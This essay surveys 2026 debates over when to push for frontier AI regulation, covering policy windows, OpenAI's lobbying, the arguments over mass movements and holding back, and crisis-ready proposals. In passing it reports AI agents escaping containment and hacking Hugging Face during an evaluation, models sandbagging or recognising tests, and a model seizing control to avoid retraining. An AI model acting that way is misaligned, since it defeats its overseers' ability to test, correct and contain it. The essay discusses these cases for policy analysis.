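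Organisations that don't mention AI risks may still know about them. The essay describes about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for AI "red lines", that named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared officials would stop reading. The count of UN submissions therefore partly reflects caution, as well as what organisations believe.

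The essay argues that advocates should speak more plainly and much more often. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A single meeting with a minister's adviser will probably achieve almost nothing, so the essay recommends that funders pay several groups to take the same message to the same officials.

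### OpenAI's version

OpenAI made its own case on 9 September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that the window was open "for now" and called for "meaningful action over policy perfection". He wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and would apply only to the few laboratories that build the most capable systems.

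OpenAI planned to support state laws until Congress acted. It endorsed four bills passed by the California legislature, covering independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. It had previously declined to endorse some of them, but said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Within a week, Lehane also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside audits.

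Lehane uses the word "window" in two senses. The window that is open "for now" is a policy window in Kingdon's sense. The other is a closing window to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it, meaning the time left in which rules could still work. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is also about that remaining time. It is the better reason for urgency because it only runs down, while politicians can lose interest in a subject and return to it, as they did between 2024 and 2026.

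### How well the premises hold up

Lehane reports that AI agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, though no AI system yet improves itself through successive generations without human involvement. It is therefore plausible that dangerous capabilities will arrive within a few years, and the case for pushing now doesn't depend on being certain that they will. Green-Lowe says we don't have to know whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2047 to see that some regulation is better than none.

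Green-Lowe is right about that, but the best time to push depends more than he allows on when the danger arrives. If it arrives in 2027, a law that takes 29 months to work will be late even if Congress starts in January. If it arrives in 2047, advocates could lose a few years and still be in time. An early push makes the most difference if the danger comes in between, perhaps around 2030. Governments can also move faster than Green-Lowe's schedule when they already have the powers they need. Biden's 2023 order gave the Commerce Department only 90 days to start requiring reports.

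The federal window that closed in January 2025 had partly reopened by the autumn of 2026, which is evidence against the worry that no later window will open. Green-Lowe has a stronger version of this worry. By the time the next window opens, the armed forces and much of the economy may already depend on AI companies. Congress would then have little leverage over the companies. Nobody can test this in advance, but it is a sensible reason to push in 2027 rather than wait until 2030.

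The French essay looks right that a lack of ideas was not the main problem, because Congress already had plenty of AI bills in the autumn of 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote on their own bill.

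But the people who wanted a law could not agree on one. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of these talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the resulting bill would let the industry police itself. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Lehane's preference for action over perfection could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether the bill would be meaningful action. Specialists can list several useful measures, which is all Green-Lowe claims, but Kingdon's model requires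 a proposal that enough elected politicians will accept.

The weakest of the four premises is that legislators can amend a law later. CFG notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, expects it to be hard to amend, and warns that it may have been premature. An amendment usually needs its own policy window, and passing the first law tends to close the window that is already open.

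CAIP's model law would have avoided part of this problem. It would have created an office whose only job was to rewrite the technical thresholds as AI changed, and it would have let citizens petition the agency about new dangers. Green-Lowe adds that waiting won't make drafting easier, because AI is changing faster each year, and that even a law that becomes obsolete protects people until then.

He estimated that CAIP's law would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. He weighed this against a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths. If a life is worth $1 million, that chance is worth $1 trillion (0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000). The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the law would have some effect and that its only costs are financial. A weak law could leave people less safe if it used up the attention that would have produced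 a stronger one.

How much harm a hasty federal law can do depends largely on whether it preempts state law. If Congress passed a modest audit requirement and left state laws alone, advocates could still push for stronger rules in California or New York, but if the requirement preempted state laws, it could eliminate rules stronger than its own.

### What OpenAI stands to gain

OpenAI will have to obey any rules it helps write, so it has good reason to want mild ones. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane turned to the states as a backup because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was foundering. Under his plan, which he calls "reverse federalism," states adopt similar laws and Congress eventually turns them into a national one.

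OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a network of political groups called Leading the Future. It launched with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians and oppose those it thinks are holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that the network wants to preempt state laws of the kind OpenAI now endorses. OpenAI replies in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that the company itself has given nothing to such groups or to any candidate. That reply covers only the company's money, and an advocate would also want to know whether its leaders would choose the state laws or preemption if they had to.

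Lehane's proposals exempt small developers, so the charge of regulatory capture that Sacks made against Amodei's plan fits them poorly. Audits are also cheap by the standards of frontier AI. Green-Lowe thinks a company with a billion dollars to spend on computing can afford a million for an audit. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that requires outside audits.

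The bigger risk is that when Congress writes the states' common rules into federal law, the last step of reverse federalism, it could also forbid states to go further. Lehane says harmonising the rules should not mean freezing them. Advocates can hold him to that by checking whether the federal bills OpenAI supports leave states free to add requirements.

Lehane also promised that companies would develop their own safety standards "with or without government support". Such standards may be useful, but they give politicians a reason to do nothing. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson was already talking about a "partnership" with AI companies. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington.

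### Can a movement open a window?

Other advocates think sustained public pressure creates policy windows, so they don't have to wait for one. Many of them concluded from California's SB 1047 that working quietly with legislators had failed. The bill's requirements were fairly light, yet leading AI companies opposed it and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Movement builders want protesters outside the system to make insiders' requests look moderate. They often cite the animal welfare movement, in which the Humane League campaigned against the meat producer Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute praised the company for investing in lab-grown meat.

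Turnout has been the problem with this plan so far, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026. A San Francisco protest against the AI race that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that larger protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks these problems share a cause, which is that a few billionaires have enormous power and no guardrails. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the groups that have organised by then will shape the law.

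Kingdon's model partly supports this argument. A movement that changes the public mood or the balance of organised interests supplies one of the conditions for coupling. But interest groups have little power to open a window in this model, so a movement could make one more likely and influence what people demand when it opens, but couldn't choose when that happens.

There is certainly public support to organise. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a poll in which 89 per cent of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers. It also raises the question of whether pressure that comes and goes can last long enough to produce good rules. Opponents of data centres came closest to opening a policy window by themselves, but their objections were mostly about electricity bills and construction.

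### Leicht's objection to a mass movement

Leicht had predicted something like this in September 2025 in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argued that safety advocates could start a popular movement but not steer it, because people join for specific demands and treat any change as betrayal, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10^25 training operations, would by then have been stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen. Leicht expected more popular causes, such as jobs, inequality and the environment, to take over the movement.

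He also thought that a movement would damage the credibility advocates already had. He argued that senators voted down the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety funders had organised that opposition, critics could have dismissed it as fake. Any extreme behaviour by activists would also discredit the experts, who often share funders with them. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum, and the group had to condemn the attack publicly.

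Movement builders have answers to most of these objections. "Pause AI" is a simpler demand than a computing threshold and doesn't go out of date as quickly. Transformer points out that decades of climate protest did not lead to comparable violence against oil executives, and suggests that organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. Extinction risk already came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll, so a coalition may be its only route onto the agenda, even if other causes could crowd it out.

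Data centres overshadowed frontier safety in the 2026 elections. This supports both Leicht's warning about capture and McCoy's view that everyday concerns can move politicians. Leicht would rather support separate groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as artists or workers. He cites Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. This approach would give McCoy some of the allies he wants without uniting them all in one coalition. A parents' group or a trade union could then support an audit bill in 2027 without taking a position on human extinction, and the bill's sponsors would not have to defend the group's other demands.

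## The case for holding back

Leicht's doubts about a popular movement grew out of an earlier argument about timing. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, written a month after Trump won the presidency, Leicht (2024) asked whether safety advocates had pushed too early when ChatGPT opened a policy window. He accepted that the evidence for the risks was strong, but doubted that advocates should have sought binding rules before most of the harms had appeared. He thought they might have done better to spend the two years after ChatGPT's release building institutions.

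### Why an early push can cost more than it gains

In late 2022 no AI model could give much help with a large cyberattack or bioterrorism, or deceive its users and escape their control. Advocates who wanted strict rules, such as default limits on training runs, had to persuade officials by describing dangers nobody had yet seen. They usually hedged, saying any one disaster was unlikely but worth preventing. Leicht thinks the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage, so officials remembered only the disasters. When the disasters didn't happen, officials had a reason to disbelieve the next warning, even if it was better founded.

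His example is AI-designed pathogens. Some decision-makers came to believe this danger was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later evidence suggested that the models of the time posed only a limited biological risk, advocates who had based their arguments on the danger lost credibility.

Leicht names no official who stopped listening, so it is hard to judge how large this loss was. The warnings also soon looked better founded. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The advocates had been early rather than wrong, though officials who felt misled in 2024 may still have considered them mistaken.

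Rules for future systems also impose burdens before they bring benefits. Companies have to file reports straight away, while nobody's life gets noticeably better. Because the danger hasn't arrived yet, sponsors can't show voters early results like the drop in poisonings that a food-hygiene law can bring within a year or two.

Early fights also create organised opponents. Many critics of California's SB 1047, from academics who favour open-source software to smaller companies, kept opposing it even after the bill's sponsors made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time, because they already knew one another and had learned which attacks worked. Green-Lowe is probably right that the big companies' lobbyists would have turned up anyway, but the academics and founders needed a bill to organise against.

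Advocates can also gain inconvenient allies. In Brussels they mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models, but to save the AI Act they had to side with a broad civil-society coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In California the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier for critics to say the bill's supporters just wanted to slow down AI. When a testing requirement suited the leading labs, civil-society groups accused the safety advocates of helping those labs capture the regulator.

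Leicht grants that the early push raised awareness of AI risk. He gives it little credit for this because he expected AI to cause medium-sized harms before it became seriously dangerous, and those harms would have raised awareness anyway. Much of his case for waiting depends on that expectation.

### Institutions first, and Leicht's exception

Leicht would have used the first window to fund the AI safety institutes, write them into law and protect them from party politics. Few companies will fight an institute that tests models by agreement, because it can't forbid anything. Its staff gain expertise that any government can use. When the next window opens, their recommendations will carry more weight than an advocacy group's.

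Leicht limited the argument in two ways. Anyone who believed that 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder than the advocates did. The argument is also weaker if AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, because smaller incidents may then never open a later window. He acknowledged that some serious scholars expect such a jump.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives some support to the assumption of smooth progress. It says that AI capabilities do not usually make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow continuously, although the overall pace may accelerate. But smooth progress in capabilities can still have sudden effects. Leicht's *A Moving Target* (July 2025) describes how AI systems might remain just short of a critical ability for many months, until a fairly small improvement lets them speed up AI research itself. A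 government waiting for visible harm would get little warning. This makes the exception considerably broader than the 2024 essay suggests.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, many people and businesses depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1910 could easily have limited the space it gave to cars but had little reason to. By 1960 it had plenty of reasons, but the city had already been built around roads. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply later.

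Bengio and colleagues call the AI version the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The dilemma is worst for the newest capabilities, which scientists understand least. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

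AI also keeps changing while governments try to regulate it. *A Moving Target* uses the EU's AI Act as its main example. Negotiators had already had to expand the Act to cover general-purpose models. Soon after they settled on a threshold for training computation, developers began to get large gains by letting models compute for longer while answering. The threshold doesn't count that computation. Leicht compares this to Singapore in the Second World War, where the British prepared heavy artillery for an attack from the sea, but the Japanese came overland from the north.

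He looked for indicators that legislators could use to judge when the technology had settled down, and found none he trusted. Companies can use the same chips for very different kinds of AI, so a new data centre reveals little about what its owner will build. Figures on jobs, growth or harm are more informative but may come too late. He wrote that if the US government had asked him that July for an ideal AI law, he could not have given a very strong answer.

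*AI Regulation*, a Stanford University essay on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, gives another reason for caution. It says that computer scientists propose technical fixes that may be illegal, and lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible.

None of this settles how long to wait. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats each risk separately, arguing that developers cannot wait for conclusive evidence about severe harms but can defer work on some risks until they know more about the capabilities involved. Legislators could also decide when to act on each risk, rather than choosing a single date for regulating AI as a whole.

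### What advocates of holding back still want

Leicht opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, partly because governments might suddenly need to act. He supports government testing capacity, reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations. These measures are useful whatever kind of AI comes next, and they help officials find out which kind is coming.

A legislature could also enact a rule now that takes effect only when a model passes a stated test or AI has a stated economic effect. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers already make similar voluntary "if-then commitments" in their safety frameworks. In principle, such a trigger solves the timing problem, because legislators don't have to guess when the danger will arrive.

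Leicht thinks rules with capability triggers would work badly. Politicians get little credit for a law that has no immediate effect. If the trigger is vague, such as an expert panel's judgment, companies can't plan for it. If it is a precise test, a developer can train a model to do badly on it deliberately to avoid the rule. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which strengthens this last objection. Capability triggers therefore depend on better testing, which is a reason to build the institutes first.

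Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, turn the preference for flexible measures into a general strategy. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. They also assume that AI will need some regulation eventually and that capable institutions take a long time to build. They conclude that governments should prepare to regulate without yet imposing heavy rules. They recommend:

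- powers to gather information from developers, and secure channels for whistleblowers;
- information-sharing with close allies;
- legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute;
- government capacity to test models before release;
- voluntary security standards that protect model weights from theft.

Winter and Bullock say these measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies. That is plausible for whistleblower channels but less so for testing, because some of the tests would be mandatory. Companies that expect stricter rules to follow also have a reason to resist the preparations. Still, the strategy should appeal to both optimists and pessimists about AI's dangers, since both would want a competent government.

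A government with no interest in AI safety may adopt AI safety measures for other reasons. Whittlestone gives three examples in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, published by Transformer after the Paris summit. AI-assisted vaccine development would appeal to ministers who want economic growth, and could protect people against engineered pathogens. Government teams that monitor AI capabilities can spot commercial opportunities and foreign threats as well as safety risks. Preparing for an AI-assisted attack on power or water systems is worthwhile whether or not a minister worries about human extinction.

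Whittlestone insists that the benefits to those other goals must be genuine, since officials will stop trusting advocates who disguise a safety measure as something else. She also wants others to keep arguing for the importance of AI safety, so she isn't asking the whole field to hold back.

Leicht himself points out a political weakness in all these modest programmes. If advocates call AI the most dangerous technology in history and then ask for a reporting requirement, the request seems too small for the problem. A politician who wants to be known for dealing with AI prefers a solution that matches the problem's scale. Advocates may therefore struggle to find a champion in Congress for the measures that are easiest to defend on the evidence.

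### When the demand for evidence becomes a reason never to act

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the strongest reply to the case for waiting. It responds to politicians, investors and academics who wanted a high standard of evidence before any far-reaching rules. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, took a similar position to theirs when he vetoed SB 1047, saying the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

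Casper and colleagues point out that industries have used this demand before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Opponents of action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change also called for more research, and the delays lasted for years. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes had made engineers more willing to overlook warnings.

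The comparison with tobacco doesn't show that people who ask for evidence about AI are wrong or insincere. A better argument against waiting is that AI companies hold much of the evidence, so governments that wait for it before requiring disclosure may never get it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on the technical choices that led to this.

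Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by making them document their work. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these, and the United States had adopted one, an AI institute.

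Their distinction also answers part of Leicht's objection to badly chosen thresholds. A crude threshold could do serious harm if it triggers a ban, but if it only triggers registration, a mistake means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

The two sides are closer on transparency rules than they first appear. In 2024 Leicht listed reporting obligations among the costs that make early regulation unpopular, but by July 2025 he was calling transparency rules "low-hanging policy fruit". The reply by Casper and colleagues is therefore strongest against people who would postpone disclosure as well. It doesn't address Leicht's political worry, because opponents who think a ban will follow may fight a process rule as hard as they would fight the ban.

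### How much of the original ground remains in 2026

Two of the three capabilities that Leicht described as missing in 2024 have since arrived at least in part, as Mythos's hacking ability and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July showed. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had dismissed most warnings about AI as hypothetical, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". The evidence on biological weapons is less clear.

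For cyberattacks, advocates no longer have to ask officials to imagine the harm, and a testing rule could bring benefits soon after its costs. But officials still don't know exactly what to require. In early June 2026, for example, the Trump administration set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned worldwide access to Mythos and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, had meanwhile suggested making companies prove that models were safe before release, as drug makers do.

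In ChinaTalk's August interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht blamed the overreaction on a lack of preparation. Officials had built no capacity for a smaller response, so they used the drastic one available. He also thought the resulting system was designed too closely around hacking. Software companies with a few weeks' early access to a model can fix many of the flaws it finds, but nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen a future model might help design.

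The June episode supports Leicht's original advice about institutions, but it also shows the problem with following only half of it. Holding back on rules makes sense only if a government builds expertise in the meantime. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that most American agencies outside the Center for AI Standards and Innovation still sorely lacked that expertise.

Waiting for visible harm looks worst for biological risks because pathogen surveillance and protective equipment take so long to prepare, although the evidence for these risks is also the thinnest. Waiting also looks bad for irreversible steps. Just Security points out that nobody can withdraw a model once a company has published its weights.

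### How Leicht's view has changed

In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Leicht still did not advocate comprehensive regulation, because he thought people knew too little about AI's future to design such rules. He proposed starting with transparency rules and government expertise, then developing a closely supervised market for independent assessment, and only then writing narrow rules for whatever problems the assessors found.

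Leicht also opposed a pause in AI development. He thought Congress was more likely to pass a simple domestic ban on new data centres than to wait for an enforceable treaty, and that chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries, possibly beyond democratic control. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* disputes much of this, including what it takes to be his unstated assumption that a pause would amount to picking a new future at random. By August, he could see merit in a modest, coordinated slowdown, but not in an indefinite halt.

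His view of timing has changed more. In 2024 he suggested that advocates might have waited until the risks were more tangible. But in March 2025 he warned in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that the spread of advanced AI could disrupt politics so badly that good policymaking became unlikely. In April 2026 he argued in *Seductive Salience* that technocrats in industry and the safety movement should settle rules that need precision before the public takes much notice. Once voters care about an issue, he thinks, the outcome depends more on the economy and the national mood than on the merits of any proposal.

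Leicht admits that this delays the public's say, but argues that voters can judge their representatives afterwards. This is only partly convincing, because the companies with the most lobbyists have a large advantage in quiet negotiations. He warns those companies that if they refuse to compromise, safety advocates will turn to populists who would regulate them more harshly.

In 2024, waiting had seemed safe to him because he expected medium-sized harms. By August 2026 he had largely dropped that expectation too. He told ChinaTalk that catastrophic risks had very few ways to become visible gradually, and that most loss-of-control incidents frightening enough to force action would themselves be catastrophic. In his view, governments should therefore make safety policy before such incidents happen. He believed good measures were already available and needed only the attention of informed policymakers,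 not a surge of public concern.

This brings him much closer to Green-Lowe on urgency. Both want independent assessment of frontier models, and Green-Lowe wants Congress to require it as soon as it can. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also expect legislation eventually, but they warn that neither the government nor outside assessors can yet test models at scale before release. They would start with voluntary reviews while building the staff and standards that a mandatory system would need.

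## The case for preparing proposals for a later crisis

Some advocates expect governments to pass major rules on frontier AI only after something has gone badly wrong. In calm times, they argue, the companies and officials who would lose from a new rule can usually block it. A crisis weakens that resistance for a few weeks or months. Politicians then have to act with little time to think, so they take up proposals that have already been drafted, preferably by people they already trust. Advocates who accept this reasoning put most of their effort into preparing for a crisis.

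### From Friedman to AI policy

The economist Milton Friedman wrote the best-known version of this argument in the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, quoted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). Friedman thought that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He therefore saw it as the job of people like himself to develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians needed them. He was partly describing his own career. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, he had promoted his policies for years before the combined inflation and stagnation of the 1970s discredited the prevailing ones.

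Kingdon's "softening up" is much the same preparatory work. But in his model, policy windows also open after elections and shifts in the national mood, so there is less reason to wait for a disaster. A finished draft is just as useful in those windows, including the one Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected after the 2026 midterms.

Some policymakers share Friedman's expectation but find it depressing. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews from late 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. Several said that governments improve their defences only after a disaster. In late 2019, one senior adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only once something had happened, as the United States had done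 with homeland security after September 2001. By then, the adviser said, it would be "too late". Another interviewee blamed a lack of time, comparing lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees partly through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common these opinions are. The adviser's remark also supports only half of the case for preparing. A crisis may convince everybody that rules are necessary, but those rules may still come too late for the people the crisis harms.

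### Chatham House's recommendations

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to international rules. Like Leicht, they see almost no chance of binding agreements on frontier AI now. They compare the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, and conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear and it hurts all the major powers about equally. It also helps if the crisis falls in a field, such as finance, where experts already have authority and institutions coordinate.

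Their first recommendation is a ready-made treaty text. Countries would settle its scope, main obligations and wording in advance. The rest would be separate modules, so negotiators could choose the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies would do as much of the enforcement as possible. The text would also set "red lines", which the Delhi declaration lacked. For example, using AI to help design a biological weapon would cross a red line and start an agreed procedure for reporting the threat.

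Wilkinson and colleagues think countries could draft such a treaty now and leave the difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until they bring it into force. This would make drafting easier, but those questions are a large part of why no treaty exists. Negotiators would have to face them during an emergency, though a partly finished text would still save them weeks of arguing about definitions.

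The paper also proposes giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, along with more money and staff who work close to political leaders. Each government would pass emergency powers in advance and state the conditions that activate them. Officials could then demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system, subject to the courts and to strict transparency rules.

American officials had no such powers in June 2026, when they cut off access to Mythos. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 21* that the government used export controls because they were already available, although Congress and earlier administrations had designed them for scarce, heavy goods like centrifuges.

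Emergency powers are of little use if nobody has the technical means to intervene. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore ask developers to build in circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and kill switches, which pause it or shut it down. Teams of experts from allied countries' safety institutes would stand ready to diagnose an incident. Until governments can inspect the systems directly, outsiders could monitor how models behave through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators monitor markets. They also recommend investing in technologies that barely exist at scale, such as chips that report how their owners are using them.

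Governments would also need to explain the crisis to the public. Chatham House recommends joint investigations, so that several countries can name the cause together, and exercises in which officials practise describing an AI incident as a shared threat without causing panic. It cites the dispute over the origin of Covid-19, which divided countries that needed to cooperate, as an example of what to avoid.

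The remaining recommendations are about communication during the emergency. Leaders would have back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and China took a step towards this in September 2026 by agreeing on a channel for AI incidents. Companies, which hold most of the information about how their models fail, would set up emergency contacts with governments and one another. Companies worried about helping competitors could share anonymised reports.

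Wilkinson and colleagues call the whole approach "explicitly second-best", since they would prefer governments to agree on rules before anyone gets hurt.

### How outsiders get a draft into use

Unlike a government, which can order its own officials to prepare, an advocacy group has to persuade someone to use its draft. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a June 2026 Substack essay about Congress by gabsherm, argued that think tanks had already written plenty of good AI proposals but that the work of getting them into position was missing.

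The essay recommends spending years getting to know the congressional staff who write legislation, because members tend to listen to people close to them before they listen to outside experts. It also recommends proposals short enough to become the starting point of a negotiation. The Treasury had a three-page draft ready before the bank rescue of 2008, and gabsherm thinks it set the terms of the debate despite its flaws. Staff should see such a draft well before the crisis, so that they remember it when it's needed. Advocates should also circulate a clear definition of the problem, because nobody knows quite what has happened in the first days of a crisis, and companies and journalists will supply the explanation if advocates don't.

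Two of Nathan and Hyams's interviews support this emphasis on early wording. One interviewee with UN experience said that you can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened. Another had helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive. The member of Congress neither understood nor cared about the subject, but the change led to significant funding for research on the ethics of catastrophic risk.

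In all three of the essay's historical examples, as gabsherm acknowledges, the legislation came from people inside government or with close ties to it. The examples are therefore weak evidence that outside groups can do the same, and an outside group probably needs an insider to adopt its text. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* points out that anyone can book time with congressional staff, even without impressive credentials. Building trust takes much longer, and gabsherm thinks AI advocates have less time for it than most. On other issues, a coalition that loses a vote can often take ten years to regroup while the danger stays about the same, but AI may become far more dangerous in two or three.

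### What a prepared package contains

Suppose an advocacy group wants developers to report serious AI incidents and to contain the systems involved. Its package might consist of:

- a one-page summary for a legislator with ten minutes to spare, giving the problem, the remedy, the cost and the agency responsible;
- a plain account of how such an incident could happen, which staff and journalists receive before one does;
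- statutory text that amends existing law where it can, in sections that legislators could pass separately, with a way for the agency to update technical definitions;
- a sponsor, ideally one from each party, with a seat on the committee that would handle the bill;
- a list of experts who would testify at a few days' notice;
- a trigger, meaning a description of the events after which the group will release the package, and the name of the person who decides.

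The text may contain a second, legal trigger that defines when officials may use an emergency power. This trigger needs precise wording because a court may have to interpret it. The group's own trigger can be looser, since a very specific one would miss any crisis nobody had foreseen.

The sponsor is probably the most valuable item and the hardest to obtain. A sponsor can introduce the bill in a quiet year and try to take it through committee, so that only a floor vote remains when the crisis comes. Senator Kennedy's bill failed in September 2026 for lack of floor time.

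Somebody also has to keep the package of proposals up to date, especially any computing thresholds in it. A bill can be drafted in advance and held until a crisis, but as Winter and Bullock point out, the institutions that would carry it out take years to build.

Some practitioners have already tried this kind of planning. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, urges people in the field to plan in detail for a moment when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world. Its author had heard that planning inspired by an earlier version helped people respond when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month. This evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't show whether any government used a proposal drafted in advance.

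### The crisis may be the catastrophe, or nobody may recognise it

People in AI safety often use "warning shot" for the crisis they expect, meaning an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to leave time to respond. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the most dangerous systems are unlikely to provide one. In its account, an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that humans could stop. Smaller disasters would come from weaker systems, and people might respond with measures that do nothing about superintelligence.

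*Preparing for a warning shot*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, replies that this picture fits current AI development less well than it once seemed to. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expected to lose its present goals might try to seize control before it could succeed. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, so one could easily overestimate its abilities. The post claims only that warning shots are likely enough to prepare for.

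The Hugging Face incident has since given the post some support, because AI systems failed alarmingly without causing a catastrophe. But according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, it happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The models were being tested on hacking and hacked more than they should have, which is weak evidence about how a system trying to take over would behave.

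*Against Wake-Up Calls* (Leicht, March 2025) gives another reason why small disasters may not come first. If safeguards stop most amateurs from misusing AI, the first successful attack may come from a determined, well-funded group and be correspondingly large. Near misses have little political effect. If an AI agent orders a pathogen and the seller becomes suspicious at the last minute, the story will interest conference audiences but probably won't make the national news. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact". Because nothing terrible has happened, a sceptic can always see the incident as a minor bug that the company has fixed.

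Even after a disaster, people might not recognize AI's role in it. Leicht expects an AI-assisted cyberattack to look much like an ordinary one, and expects politicians to respond by tightening the security of power grids and hospitals. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, PauseAI US founder Holly Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients by various means. One hospital reports a power cut and another reports a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have moved on.

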